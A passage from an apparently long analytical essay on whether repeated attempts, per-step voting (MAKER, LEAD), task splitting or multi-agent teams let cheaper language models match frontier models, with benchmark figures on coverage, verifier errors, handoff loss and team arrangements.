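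coverage ≈ exp(a·kᵇ)

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Both are negative when coverage rises with k, so the formula always approaches 100% as k grows, even for a model that could never solve some of the problems. The data include at least one apparent exception. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, all eight models in the older Pythia family stayed at zero after 10,000 attempts, while the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

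Pythia did far better in mathematics. Its 160-million-parameter version, tiny even then, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Only the final answer counts, and it is often a short number, so some of those successes may be lucky guesses.

Selecting the right answer was much harder on MATH, where a user has no tests to run. Coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote and with reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Iyengar reanalysed the published attempts and found that the accuracy of majority voting levelled off near 43%. The extra coverage comes from problems that the model solves only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts,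 so a majority vote on those problems picks a wrong answer.

### A task with a live score

Repeated independent attempts also raised scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended engineering problems from machine learning research. Joel Becker recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that he and his colleagues expected the agents of the time, which ran on models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to stop improving fairly soon. Scores seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but more data showed that they kept rising. A single attempt typically reached a plateau, so the continued gains came from starting again.

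RE-Bench problems have no single right answer, which makes them look more like real research than mathematics test problems do. But an RE-Bench agent can usually see its score while it works, so a simple program can run one attempt after another and keep the one with the best score, without a judge.

The gains from keeping the best of many scores also tend to slow down. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts would add less than the one before, which is consistent with a curve that keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

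Becker thinks RE-Bench tasks are probably easier for AI agents, in some ways, than other tasks that take people as long. The experiment also compares each agent with itself at lower spending, so it doesn't show whether a weak agent's best attempt would beat a strong agent's first.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests are good verifiers only if they catch most mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues (2024) studied programming tests that do not meet this standard. According to Iyengar, they showed that incorrect programs that pass the tests limit what retries can achieve, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

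The evidence comes from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises for which other researchers later wrote extended tests. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones is a false acceptance, so using both sets of tests measures the verifier's errors directly. Stroebl and colleagues found that the rate of false acceptances was strongly correlated with a model's single-attempt success rate. Iyengar confirmed this on both collections and saw the same ordering of models on CodeContests.

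The tests accepted 1.5% of the weakest model's wrong programs, the lowest rate of any model tested, but weak models also write many more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right one time in ten, and the tests accept every correct program and 1.5% of the wrong ones. About 12% of the accepted programs are then wrong, so retries cannot raise the model's accuracy above about 88%. A strong model may well reach that level in one attempt on an easy set of exercises.

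When reward models score the answers, the problem seems to be calibration. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a large and a small Llama model. With 16 of 19 reward models, the large model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared when each Llama model had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold for a user to adjust.

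Rejecting too many attempts can also lower the success rate. On one set of software issues, an agent with a single attempt at each solved 32.5%. The rate fell to 25.1% when a language model had to approve each repair first.

Iyengar's data also show how often judges make the same mistakes. Of 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, a third convinced at least six of eight judges, and asking nine times instead of once barely helped. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, asking nine times added 4.8 percentage points when the judges had 64 attempts to choose from.

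A more elaborate selector, which combined the scores of many verifiers, reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it reached about 43%, worse than a single call to a judge. Users can't easily predict which selector will work, so they need to test them on a sample of problems with known answers.

### Eight attempts by a small model

Sunkaraneni and colleagues came closest to directly testing many cheap attempts against one expensive one. They ran GPT-5.4 nano eight times on each of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are similar to those in SWE-bench Lite. Critics and a pairwise comparator then chose among the finished repairs without access to the tests that scored the result.

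A single run solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of the eight runs was correct on 79.0%, and the repair the system selected was correct on 76.4%. The selector therefore achieved 78% of the improvement a perfect selector would have achieved. Claude Opus 4.5, in its "Thinking" setting, has the same reported score of 76.4%.

The costs were similar too. The nano system solved 75.5% of tasks at $0.97 per task with one comparator vote per pair, and 76.2% at $1.10 with three votes. Opus 4.5 cost $1.05 per task. Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, since provider settings, caching and budgets differ. Taken at face value, the results show that the nano system matched Opus 4.5 but saved no real money.

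The match supports only limited conclusions. GPT-5.4 nano is a small closed model, so the result is not direct evidence about models that anyone can download. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and several newer Claude models had overtaken it by late 2026. The initial gap was also modest, at about nine points.

More attempts would not have taken nano much further either. Of the 118 tasks the system failed, 105 had no correct repair among the eight, and the selector missed a correct one on only 13. Doubling to sixteen runs per task raised coverage to 79.2%, which is one more task out of 500. If every further doubling also added one task, reaching 85% would take more than eight billion runs per task. An extrapolation from one task is very crude, but DeepSeek's coverage in 2024 rose much faster, by about five percentage points per doubling on average, probably because it started so low and could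 solve many issues occasionally.

### The open-weight result

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Its coverage was 79.2%, practically the same as nano's, but selection worked much less well. The chosen repair was correct on 67.0% of tasks when the comparator could not look at the rest of the project's code, and on 69.6% when it could. The published recovery rates imply that a single Qwen attempt succeeds about 63% of the time.

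| Test and setting | Single attempt | Coverage | After selection | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B, comparator without project code | about 63% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B, comparator with project code | about 63% | 79.2% | 69.6% | 40% |
| MATH, two hardest levels | 48.8% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 85% |
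| miniF2F-hard, formal proofs | 19.5% | 32.3% | 25.0% | 43% |

With a perfect selector, Qwen would have beaten Opus 4.5 by almost three points. With the real one it fell about seven points short.

The comparator was the weak part. Given one correct and one wrong Qwen repair, it preferred the correct one about 54% of the time without access to the project's code and 59% with access, counting a tie as half. Access probably helped because a repair may be only a few changed lines, and whether they work can depend on code in other files. It also made each judgment substantially slower.

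Repeated votes help only with pairs that the comparator tends to get right, and the nano results suggest that it consistently got some pairs wrong. Going beyond three votes per pair helped little, even though the system was still almost three points below its coverage.

Comparing answers in pairs had an advantage over grading them one at a time. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, critics grading answers individually gave the same top score to more than one answer 56% of the time with two attempts and 93% of the time with eight. Pairwise comparison consistently recovered between 77% and 80% of the possible gain.

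The selector's gain on formal proofs could be due to chance (p = 0.064). This gain matters little in practice, because a proof checker can identify the correct proofs and deliver the full 32.3%. In other settings, a simple rule did better than a weak judge, and one badly aligned comparator did worse than no selection.

### Problems that everybody fails

Iyengar traced the slow growth of coverage on MATH to the 44 of 128 problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solves. After 10,000 attempts, only two of the 128 problems remained unsolved, so the model must have produced a correct answer to at least 42 of the 44. A user without an answer key would rarely have found the correct answers to these problems.

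Splitting the attempts between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B improved the result on MATH by 1.6 points. The improvement would have been about five points if the models had failed independently, but they tend to fail on the same problems.

Software agents also tend to fail on the same issues. Iyengar looked at the official results of 175 agent systems on SWE-bench Verified, with one result per system for each issue. Of the 500 issues, 26 were not solved by any system, and 67 were solved by fewer than 5% of the systems. A few of the 26 might have faulty tests, and some might have been solved on another attempt. Still, these systems came from many developers, and copies of a single model should be less varied.

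Together, the 175 systems solved 94.8% of the issues, compared with 79.2% for sixteen runs of GPT-5.4 nano. Some of the systems may use stronger models, so the gap can't be attributed to variety alone. The result does show that most of the issues nano missed were solvable.

Cheap attempts are most useful when money is short and the problems are fairly easy. Iyengar priced models by size, so one attempt with Llama-3-70B-Instruct cost about eight times as much as one with the 8B version. A budget of four 8B attempts was therefore too small for even one 70B attempt, but in a simulation it covered three 8B attempts and some checking, which solved 36% of the MATH problems. With a large budget, using the strongest model for everything was close to the best choice.

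Brown and colleagues had also found that the better model depended on the task. For the same amount of computation, the small Llama model had higher coverage than the large one on MATH, but the large one almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests. CodeContests was also the harder benchmark. In Iyengar's experiments on it, which used real tests as the verifier, a 64-fold increase in budget raised the success rate from 2.9% to 15.3%.

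Pricing can also change whether cheaper models are worth using. On CodeContests, the strongest model was the best buy if all models cost the same per token, or if the price grew only with the square root of a model's size. When the price rose faster than that, mixing in cheaper models was worthwhile.

### Five Qwen models against one call to Fable 5

More recently, slee-persis claimed in the GitHub repository *GVS5H* that five Qwen3.8-27B models match Claude Fable 5 on LiveCodeBench Hard. slee-persis also claims that using the five models costs a fifth as much as using Fable 5, and that they can instead be run at home on a single graphics processor. LiveCodeBench consists of problems from programming contests, and "hard" is its most difficult category.

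A French article, *Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard*, appears to describe the same experiment. The five agents worked inside Memdoor, software that lets a coding agent read files, change code and run checks. A Memdoor workflow coordinates parallel tasks and includes steps for checking and approving the results. The Qwen team scored 9.6 and Fable 5 scored 8.0, but Fable 5 had only a single call.

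The result has at least two possible explanations. Five attempts may have made up for a weaker model, which would support the substitution argument. Or the workflow may account for most of the result, since an agent that can run its program, see it fail and repair it has a large advantage over a model that must write the program in one go. Testing one Qwen agent in the same workflow would show how much the other four contribute. Testing Fable 5 in that workflow would show whether the five Qwen agents still match it when both sides have the same tools.

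The interpretation of the 9.6 also depends on how the workflow picks its final answer. A contest problem normally comes with a few example inputs and outputs, and agents can write more tests. If the workflow used only these tests to choose, a user could expect similar results on a new problem of the same kind. If the hidden tests that score the benchmark played any part in the choice, the 9.6 would be a coverage figure, like DeepSeek's 56% in 2024.

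Example tests are a fairly good way to check solutions to contest problems. Iyengar found that wrong programs rarely passed the public tests in CodeContests. Agreement between the five agents would be weaker evidence that a program is correct, since the agents are copies of one model.

Ruby on Rails (2026), the web framework project, published independent results for 17 models on 21 coding tasks, with 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5 passed 90% of its runs and Qwen3.8-27B passed 76%, so Qwen failed more than twice as often. A few retries could plausibly close this gap if Qwen fails mostly because it is inconsistent, but an average pass rate doesn't show whether that is the reason.

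The cost advantage may not last long either. The 63 runs cost $146 with Fable 5 and $75 with its successor, Fable 5.1, which passed one more. If the cost of contest problems fell in the same proportion, an approach that costs a fifth as much as Fable 5 would cost about two fifths as much as Fable 5.1.

Even if a perfectly controlled experiment showed repeated attempts by Qwen3.8-27B matching a frontier agent on LiveCodeBench Hard, the result would cover only a narrow kind of work. The problem statement contains everything the agent needs to know, the answer is a short program, and a failed attempt uses only a little computing time. The result would suggest that Qwen3.8-27B has the knowledge for most of these problems and mainly lacks reliability. A large software project also requires an agent to find out what the problem is and to stay consistent with its earlier decisions, and contest problems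 barely test either skill.

### From benchmarks to open-ended work

Negative results from these experiments carry over to other work more easily than positive ones. If a weak model's coverage is still below a frontier model's single-attempt score after as many attempts as the user can afford, better judging of its attempts will not raise it to that score. For example, sixteen runs of GPT-5.4 nano could not match a frontier agent that solved 85% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. The user would have to change something about the attempts, such as the model, the tools or the way the work is divided.

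A positive result depends on a selector that works without access to the correct answers, and such selectors are probably harder to build for open-ended work. The comparator for Qwen's repairs did better when given the whole project, but it was still right only 59% of the time. Judging a research plan or the design of a large program takes more context than judging a repair, and there may be no test to check the judgment afterwards.

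Passing the tests is not always enough in software, either. Becker points to earlier work with Parker Whitfill and others, in which they concluded that project maintainers would reject many of the repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests, even after allowing for the fact that maintainers also reject a good deal of human work. Repeated attempts with test-based selection would find more repairs that pass, but maintainers would reject some of them. The experiments with retries don't measure whether weaker models produce more of these unwanted repairs than stronger ones do, which would be useful to know.

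Human review could replace automatic judging, but it would cost much more. Eight runs of GPT-5.4 nano with automatic judging cost about a dollar. If an engineer paid $60 an hour spent ten minutes reviewing each of the eight repairs, the review would cost $80, and a stronger model that gets the work right more often would easily be worth its price.

Some open-ended tasks do have an easy, reliable check. Becker says heavy spending on tokens seems to suit machine learning experiments that reward trying many inexpensive options, and large software projects that people can split up. An intruder trying to break into a computer system is also well placed, since a working exploit is easy to recognise. But a benchmark gives every attempt a fresh copy of the environment, whereas the operators of a real system may change its passwords after the first attempt.

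## Experiments that split tasks into small steps

An agent that restarts a task after a failure loses every step it had got right. A weak model that caught each error at the step where it occurred might finish tasks it would almost never complete by retrying from the start. MAKER, a method that Cognizant AI Lab published in November 2025, tries to do this by splitting a task into single steps and holding a vote on each one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a puzzle that takes more than a million moves.

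### How MAKER works

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

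MAKER uses separate model calls for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program copies that position into the next prompt. No prompt includes the reasoning from earlier calls, so confused reasoning can't carry over from one move to the next.

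The program discards replies that look unreliable. In the main run, it rejected any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that once a model's reasoning went wrong, it tended to write long, circular answers or break the format. Roughly one in ten replies over about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter replies.

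The program counts each remaining reply as a vote and collects more replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the voting ends after three replies if they are identical. If one of the first three differs, the leading answer needs at least four votes.

### The arithmetic of voting on each step

Let p be the chance that one reply is right. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, and the right answer then wins with probability:

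success on one step = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Each extra vote of required lead multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by p/(1 − p). The weaker agent from the earlier example of compounding errors gets each step right with probability 0.98, so its odds on one reply are 49 to 1. With a required lead of three votes (k = 3), the odds become 49³, or about 118,000 to 1, and a 400-step task succeeds about 99.7% of the time. Each step takes 3.1 calls on average, so the whole task takes about 1,250.

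A user who retried the whole task instead would need about 18,000 runs, or more than seven million calls, to reach 99.7%, plus a perfect verifier to identify a run that worked.

Voting also narrows the gap between the weaker agent and the frontier agent. The frontier agent in that example, at 0.998 per step, reaches 99.8% with k = 2 in about 800 calls. When both agents use voting, the weaker one needs only about one and a half times as many calls, instead of about 1,900 attempts for each frontier attempt, so it would cost less overall if its calls were much cheaper.

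The cost per step rises little as tasks get longer, because the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.98, a million-step task needs k = 5 for a 95% chance of success.

The agents have to vote at every step, or nearly every step. Two replies that each cover 100 moves agree only if all 100 moves match, which becomes unlikely as the error rate rises. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, at p = 0.98, reaching the same vote lead costs about seven times as much with 100 steps per call as with one, and about 3,000 times as much with all 400 steps in one call.

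### The million-step run

For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI that does not write out long reasoning before it answers. If the model makes one error per thousand steps, requiring a two-vote lead gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a three-vote lead gives about 99.9%. They required a three-vote lead (k = 3), and all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

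The run took at least 3.1 million calls. The shortest replies in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the model probably wrote more than 800 million tokens. The researchers acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether models can follow instructions for a very long time.

The choice of model affected the cost more than the extra votes did. Meyerson and colleagues projected the cost of the run from a sample of steps and found that gpt-4.1-mini would save thousands of dollars compared with the other closed models they considered. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made an error, because it would still have needed a million calls. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the researchers passed it over because its hosting service was less reliable.

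This is probably the strongest single result in favour of the argument that many weaker agents can replace a frontier agent. It also gives reason for caution, because some steps were much harder for the model than others for no apparent reason. One step took 18 votes because the model kept mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the run. The actual number was much higher when the program repaired badly formatted replies, and it fell when the program discarded them.

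### Steps on which the vote goes wrong

The Towers of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well. The steps are known in advance, each has one right answer, and a program can easily check whether two answers match. The right answer was also the most common one at every step, which is harder to guarantee in other tasks. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one at some step, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, and one such step is enough to make the whole task fail even if the other steps are almost perfect.

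In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps of this kind in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of red checkers faces a row of blue ones with one empty cell between them, and the two colours must swap places by sliding and jumping. With n checkers on each side, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even the larger versions are thousands of times shorter than the Hanoi run. The prompt again included a complete strategy. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle.

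| Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With a three-vote lead | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting helped a great deal with 11 checkers but not at all with 13. Most steps had an error rate near zero, but with 12 or more checkers o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, so more votes would only have made the wrong answer more likely to win. It chose the right move but left out one checker from a long row of the same colour when it copied the board.

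A simple program could probably have caught this error by counting the checkers. MAKER's format check does something similar for Hanoi by rejecting any position where a disk is missing or appears twice. Pushkin and Abbé left such a filter out of their comparison, so they may underestimate what MAKER could achieve on this puzzle. They doubt that filtering would catch every consistent error, though, and someone has to know what to check for. When a check is available, the right answer only has to turn up occasionally rather than be the most common one.

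The paper's own method, LEAD, changes how the model handles the hard steps. The model first produces several independent answers, and if they all agree, LEAD accepts that answer. Otherwise, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards predictions that contradict moves it has already accepted and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest.

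This works because a step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. On the hardest step of a 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. So the model was able to solve the step, but splitting the task into single moves had hidden that ability. Such hard steps differ from true blind spots, which the model would get wrong from any starting point.

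The extra predictions use many more tokens. At 13 checkers with o4-mini, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. LEAD also relies on disagreement among answers to detect a hard step. For GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers, the first answers were so often unanimous and wrong that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 per move.

Mixing models might be a cheaper remedy. The hard steps at 13 checkers differed considerably between models, whereas models tended to fail on the same mathematics problems and software issues. A vote among several models could therefore correct some of the errors that copies of one model share, although Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

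Theory offers limited help with such errors. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) shows how to predict what share of a task's parts a network of agents will leave unresolved. But it treats every failure as a missing answer, such as a timeout or a lost message, and leaves out confident mistakes and errors that agents share.

### What gets lost between steps

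Each call in the Hanoi run received the complete position of the puzzle in a few lines of text. Most work can't be described so briefly, so one agent has to summarize what it has done for the next, and the summary may leave out something important. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs this loss against the benefit of a fresh start, since models tend to make more errors as their input grows.

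They measure each loss as −ln(S), where S is a probability of success, so that the losses from successive steps add up. Suppose that every step adds d to the loss of each later step by making the text longer, and that each handoff adds a loss of h. If the summaries are short, handing over after every step gives a lower total loss than never handing over once the task is longer than about 2h/d steps. With their example values of h = 0.02 and d = 0.002, that is about 20 steps. The best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h/d), or four to five in this example. If longer text does not make later steps less likely to succeed, d is zero and splitting the task never reduces the total loss.

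In one experiment, gpt-oss-20b had to keep a running balance for ledgers of up to 100 transactions. Some entries referred to earlier ones only by number, so the agent had to find or remember the amounts. One system worked through the whole ledger in a single conversation. The other started a new conversation every five transactions and gave each new agent a short note from the previous one.

| Transactions | Single conversation | New agent every five |
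|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 69% |
| 50 | 6% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 11% |

The percentages are the share of ledgers in which every transaction was correct, apart from percentage fees, and the balance was copied correctly into every note. Splitting the task clearly helped. In the single conversation, the error rate per transaction rose from under 3% at the start to about 70% once the text exceeded 36,000 tokens. The split system also read a tenth as much text at 100 transactions.

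Even so, it failed on nine in ten of the longest ledgers, because the fresh agents still got about 3% of transactions wrong. Voting on each transaction might have removed many of these errors, but the experiment didn't include it. Voting could not have restored information missing from a note. Such losses also compound, and Anchan and Sen calculate that a million-step task needs a handoff loss of about one in a million or less. MAKER could meet that requirement because it passed on the whole position.

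### A split that helped the strongest model most

The ledger test compares a weak model with itself, so it doesn't show whether splitting brings weak models closer to strong ones. Anchan and Sen also cite a test in which splitting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% to 96.5%. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported those figures in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* and ran the same test on two weaker models.

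Each of their 588 problems contains a month of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. The question is which investor could have reached a given profit or loss first, or last. The researchers designed the split themselves. One agent reads the question and lists the investors and targets, another finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculations for one investor at a time. A Python program passes the pieces between them and determines which investor was first or last. The researchers compared this method with generating five complete answers and taking a majority vote.

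| Model | Vote among five answers | Cost | Expert split | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | $478 | 96.5% | $555 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | $15 | 36.1% | $5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | $170 | 22.6% | $245 |

The gap between GPT-5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B almost doubled, from 31 points to 60. GPT-OSS-120B with the expert split still scored well below GPT-5 without it. GPT-4o gained almost nothing because it kept making mistakes in finding and calculating the numbers. In Anchan and Sen's terms, a split removes the errors that come from long texts, so a model that also fails on short texts has little to gain.

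This counts against the idea that a good split is enough to make a weak model strong, but it counts less against MAKER, which also votes on each part. A typical problem here has roughly a dozen parts, with about four investors and three calculations for each. If every part has to be right and errors are independent, GPT-OSS-120B gets each part right about 92% of the time. Requiring a three-vote lead on each part would then raise its overall accuracy to about 99%. That calculation is very rough, and it would fail if the model consistently misread the same tables, as o4-mini consistently miscopied the same boards. The expert design, as described, has no votes on the parts, so its results don't show whether the errors are independent or consistent. Adding votes to find out would be cheap at these prices.

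### When ordinary code does the steps

Splitting a task can also remove some of the model's work. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tested this with 3D scene-editing software that turns a user's typed request into an operation on named objects. It tested nine models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop, to Claude Fable 5.1. At first, each model had to work out the entire command. Then ordinary code chose the object and operation wherever the request was unambiguous, and the model mainly filled in the values.

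| Task | Smallest model, before | Fable 5.1, before | Smallest model, after | Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Finding the object | 5% | 68% | 91% | 91% |
| Filling in values | 68% | 95% | 86% | 91% |
| Naming an unlabelled object | 67% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Overall | 27% | 89% | 85% | 90% |

After the change, all nine models scored 86% on choosing the operation, and eight of the nine scored 91% on finding the object. Scores on those two tasks mostly measure the code, so they are weak evidence that the models are equally capable. The code was also worse than Fable 5.1 at choosing the operation, and lowered its score from 100% to 86%. The models still supplied the values, so that task compares them more fairly, and on it the smallest model came within five points of Fable 5.1.

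The models remained unequal at naming objects that had no label. Gowda had nine test items for this task and 22 for each of the other three in the table, so the exact percentages mean little. The gap still matters, because the code can find "the lamp" only if it already has a label. The one task that still depended on a model's ability was therefore producing the labels that the split needs to work.

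### Who works out the steps

People decided how to split the task in all these experiments. Meyerson and colleagues put the solving rule for the Towers of Hanoi into every prompt, so the model only had to apply it. The models could probably have supplied the rule too, since it is the one they most often produce when given no strategy. But it is a standard solution to a famous puzzle, so recalling it is weak evidence that a model can plan unfamiliar work.

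In a smaller trial by the same team, copies of gpt-4.1-mini had to split a multiplication into simpler parts themselves, solve those parts and combine the results, voting on each stage. The system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. A weak model can therefore do some of its own splitting, though long multiplication is an easy case because many textbooks explain the method.

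The results are much worse on the share-price problems. Jwalapuram and colleagues tried six systems that design or manage a group of agents automatically. The largest gain over the five-answer vote was 6.6 points, for GPT-OSS-120B at five times the cost, and none of the systems significantly improved GPT-4o. GPT-5 gained at most 6 points, compared with almost 40 from the human design. One system, AFlow, searches for a good workflow by trial and error. Half of the 14 workflows it produced across several tests ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, so in those cases it had found no split. Finding the split was clearly harder here than carrying it out, although GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model and newer models may plan better.

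Voting is also less useful for plans than for moves. Two good plans rarely match word for word, so a program can't count them as votes for the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but voting would then depend on a judge that may again be unreliable. An early mistake in a plan may also go unnoticed until many later steps depend on it. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no usable split, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

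A split designed by a person can still be worth the effort when the same kind of task comes up often, as with the share-price split, which was used 588 times. For a one-off task, designing the split may take longer than doing the work. A frontier model can instead write the plan, and copies of a cheap model can carry it out. The frontier model then does only a small part of the work, but the user still depends on it, and its developer can refuse the request.

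## Experiments with teams of communicating agents

On most projects, agents find things out as they work, and what one learns can change what the others should do, so a plan written in advance may stop working. Agents that exchange messages can share these findings, unlike copies that make separate attempts or vote on a fixed list of steps. A team of communicating agents could therefore, in principle, take on work that nobody has fully split up beforehand.

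### What communication costs

An agent working alone can see everything it has done, at least until the record gets too long. In a team, each agent sees only its own work and the others' reports, which, like handoff notes, can leave out something important. Suppose one agent notices that some old customer records have no address, but doesn't mention it because its own task is finished. If another agent then writes code that expects an address in every record, the program will fail even though both agents completed their tasks.

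The agents' understanding of the work also diverges as each one makes changes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, cites a figure of 34% overlap in agents' understanding after ten interactions.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base a more formal argument on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, X everything that one agent has read, and M a message that the agent writes from X. Then:

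I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here, I is the amount of information one thing gives about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it is based on, and it often contains less. If an agent has identified which of 16 files contains a fault but reports only that the file is among the first eight, it passes on one of the four bits of information it has.

The argument depends on the assumptions that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read and that both sides can use the same number of reasoning tokens. A team can therefore become competitive if the single agent makes poor use of a long text, or if the team uses more tokens. Tran and Kiela tested this on multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts from several places. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, single agents consistently matched or beat teams.

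Giving a team and a single agent the same token budget is a stricter test than necessary to show that cheap agents can replace a frontier agent, because users of a cheap model expect to use more tokens. But they could also use the extra tokens for retries or a longer run, so a team is worth using only if it does better than either.

### Four ways to arrange a team

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with three working agents.

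- In an independent team, the agents work without any contact, and a final step joins their outputs together. Nobody votes or checks, so this is a weaker system than repeated attempts with a verifier.
- In a centralized team, the agents report only to an orchestrator, which can give out more work for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralized team, the agents have no leader. They debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
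- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send each other some messages directly.

The arrangement determines how fast communication can grow as agents are added. If every agent may message every other, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three agents, 28 for eight and 496 for 32. If all messages go through an orchestrator, each new agent adds only one connection, but the orchestrator has to read every message. In practice, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, compared with 11.4 for independent teams, 26.1 for decentralized, 27.7 for centralized and 44.3 for hybrid teams.

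### Gains on finance, losses on planning

The Google and MIT study covers 260 combinations of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. The main experiments used nine closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average success rates across models.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
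|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
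| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Kim and colleagues report relative changes ranging from +80.8% for centralized teams on Finance Agent to −70.0% for independent teams on PlanCraft. These correspond to a gain of 28 percentage points and a loss of 40. Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, the effect of using a team was −0.3%.

Records of individual runs help explain the difference. On a question about a merger, one agent in a centralized team studied the news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and did not get far enough with any of them.

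In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, since looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could see the inventory. The agents' messages to each other used up budget they needed for the task.

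The study was meant to give every arrangement equal computing, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other figures in it suggest that the teams used more. The three workers in a centralized team could take up to 45 turns between them, while a single agent was limited to ten. Centralized teams solved almost the same share of tasks as single agents but had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses are stronger evidence against them, and the gain on Finance Agent is less impressive because a single agent with more turns might have covered the same sources.

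### Amplified errors and the 45% threshold

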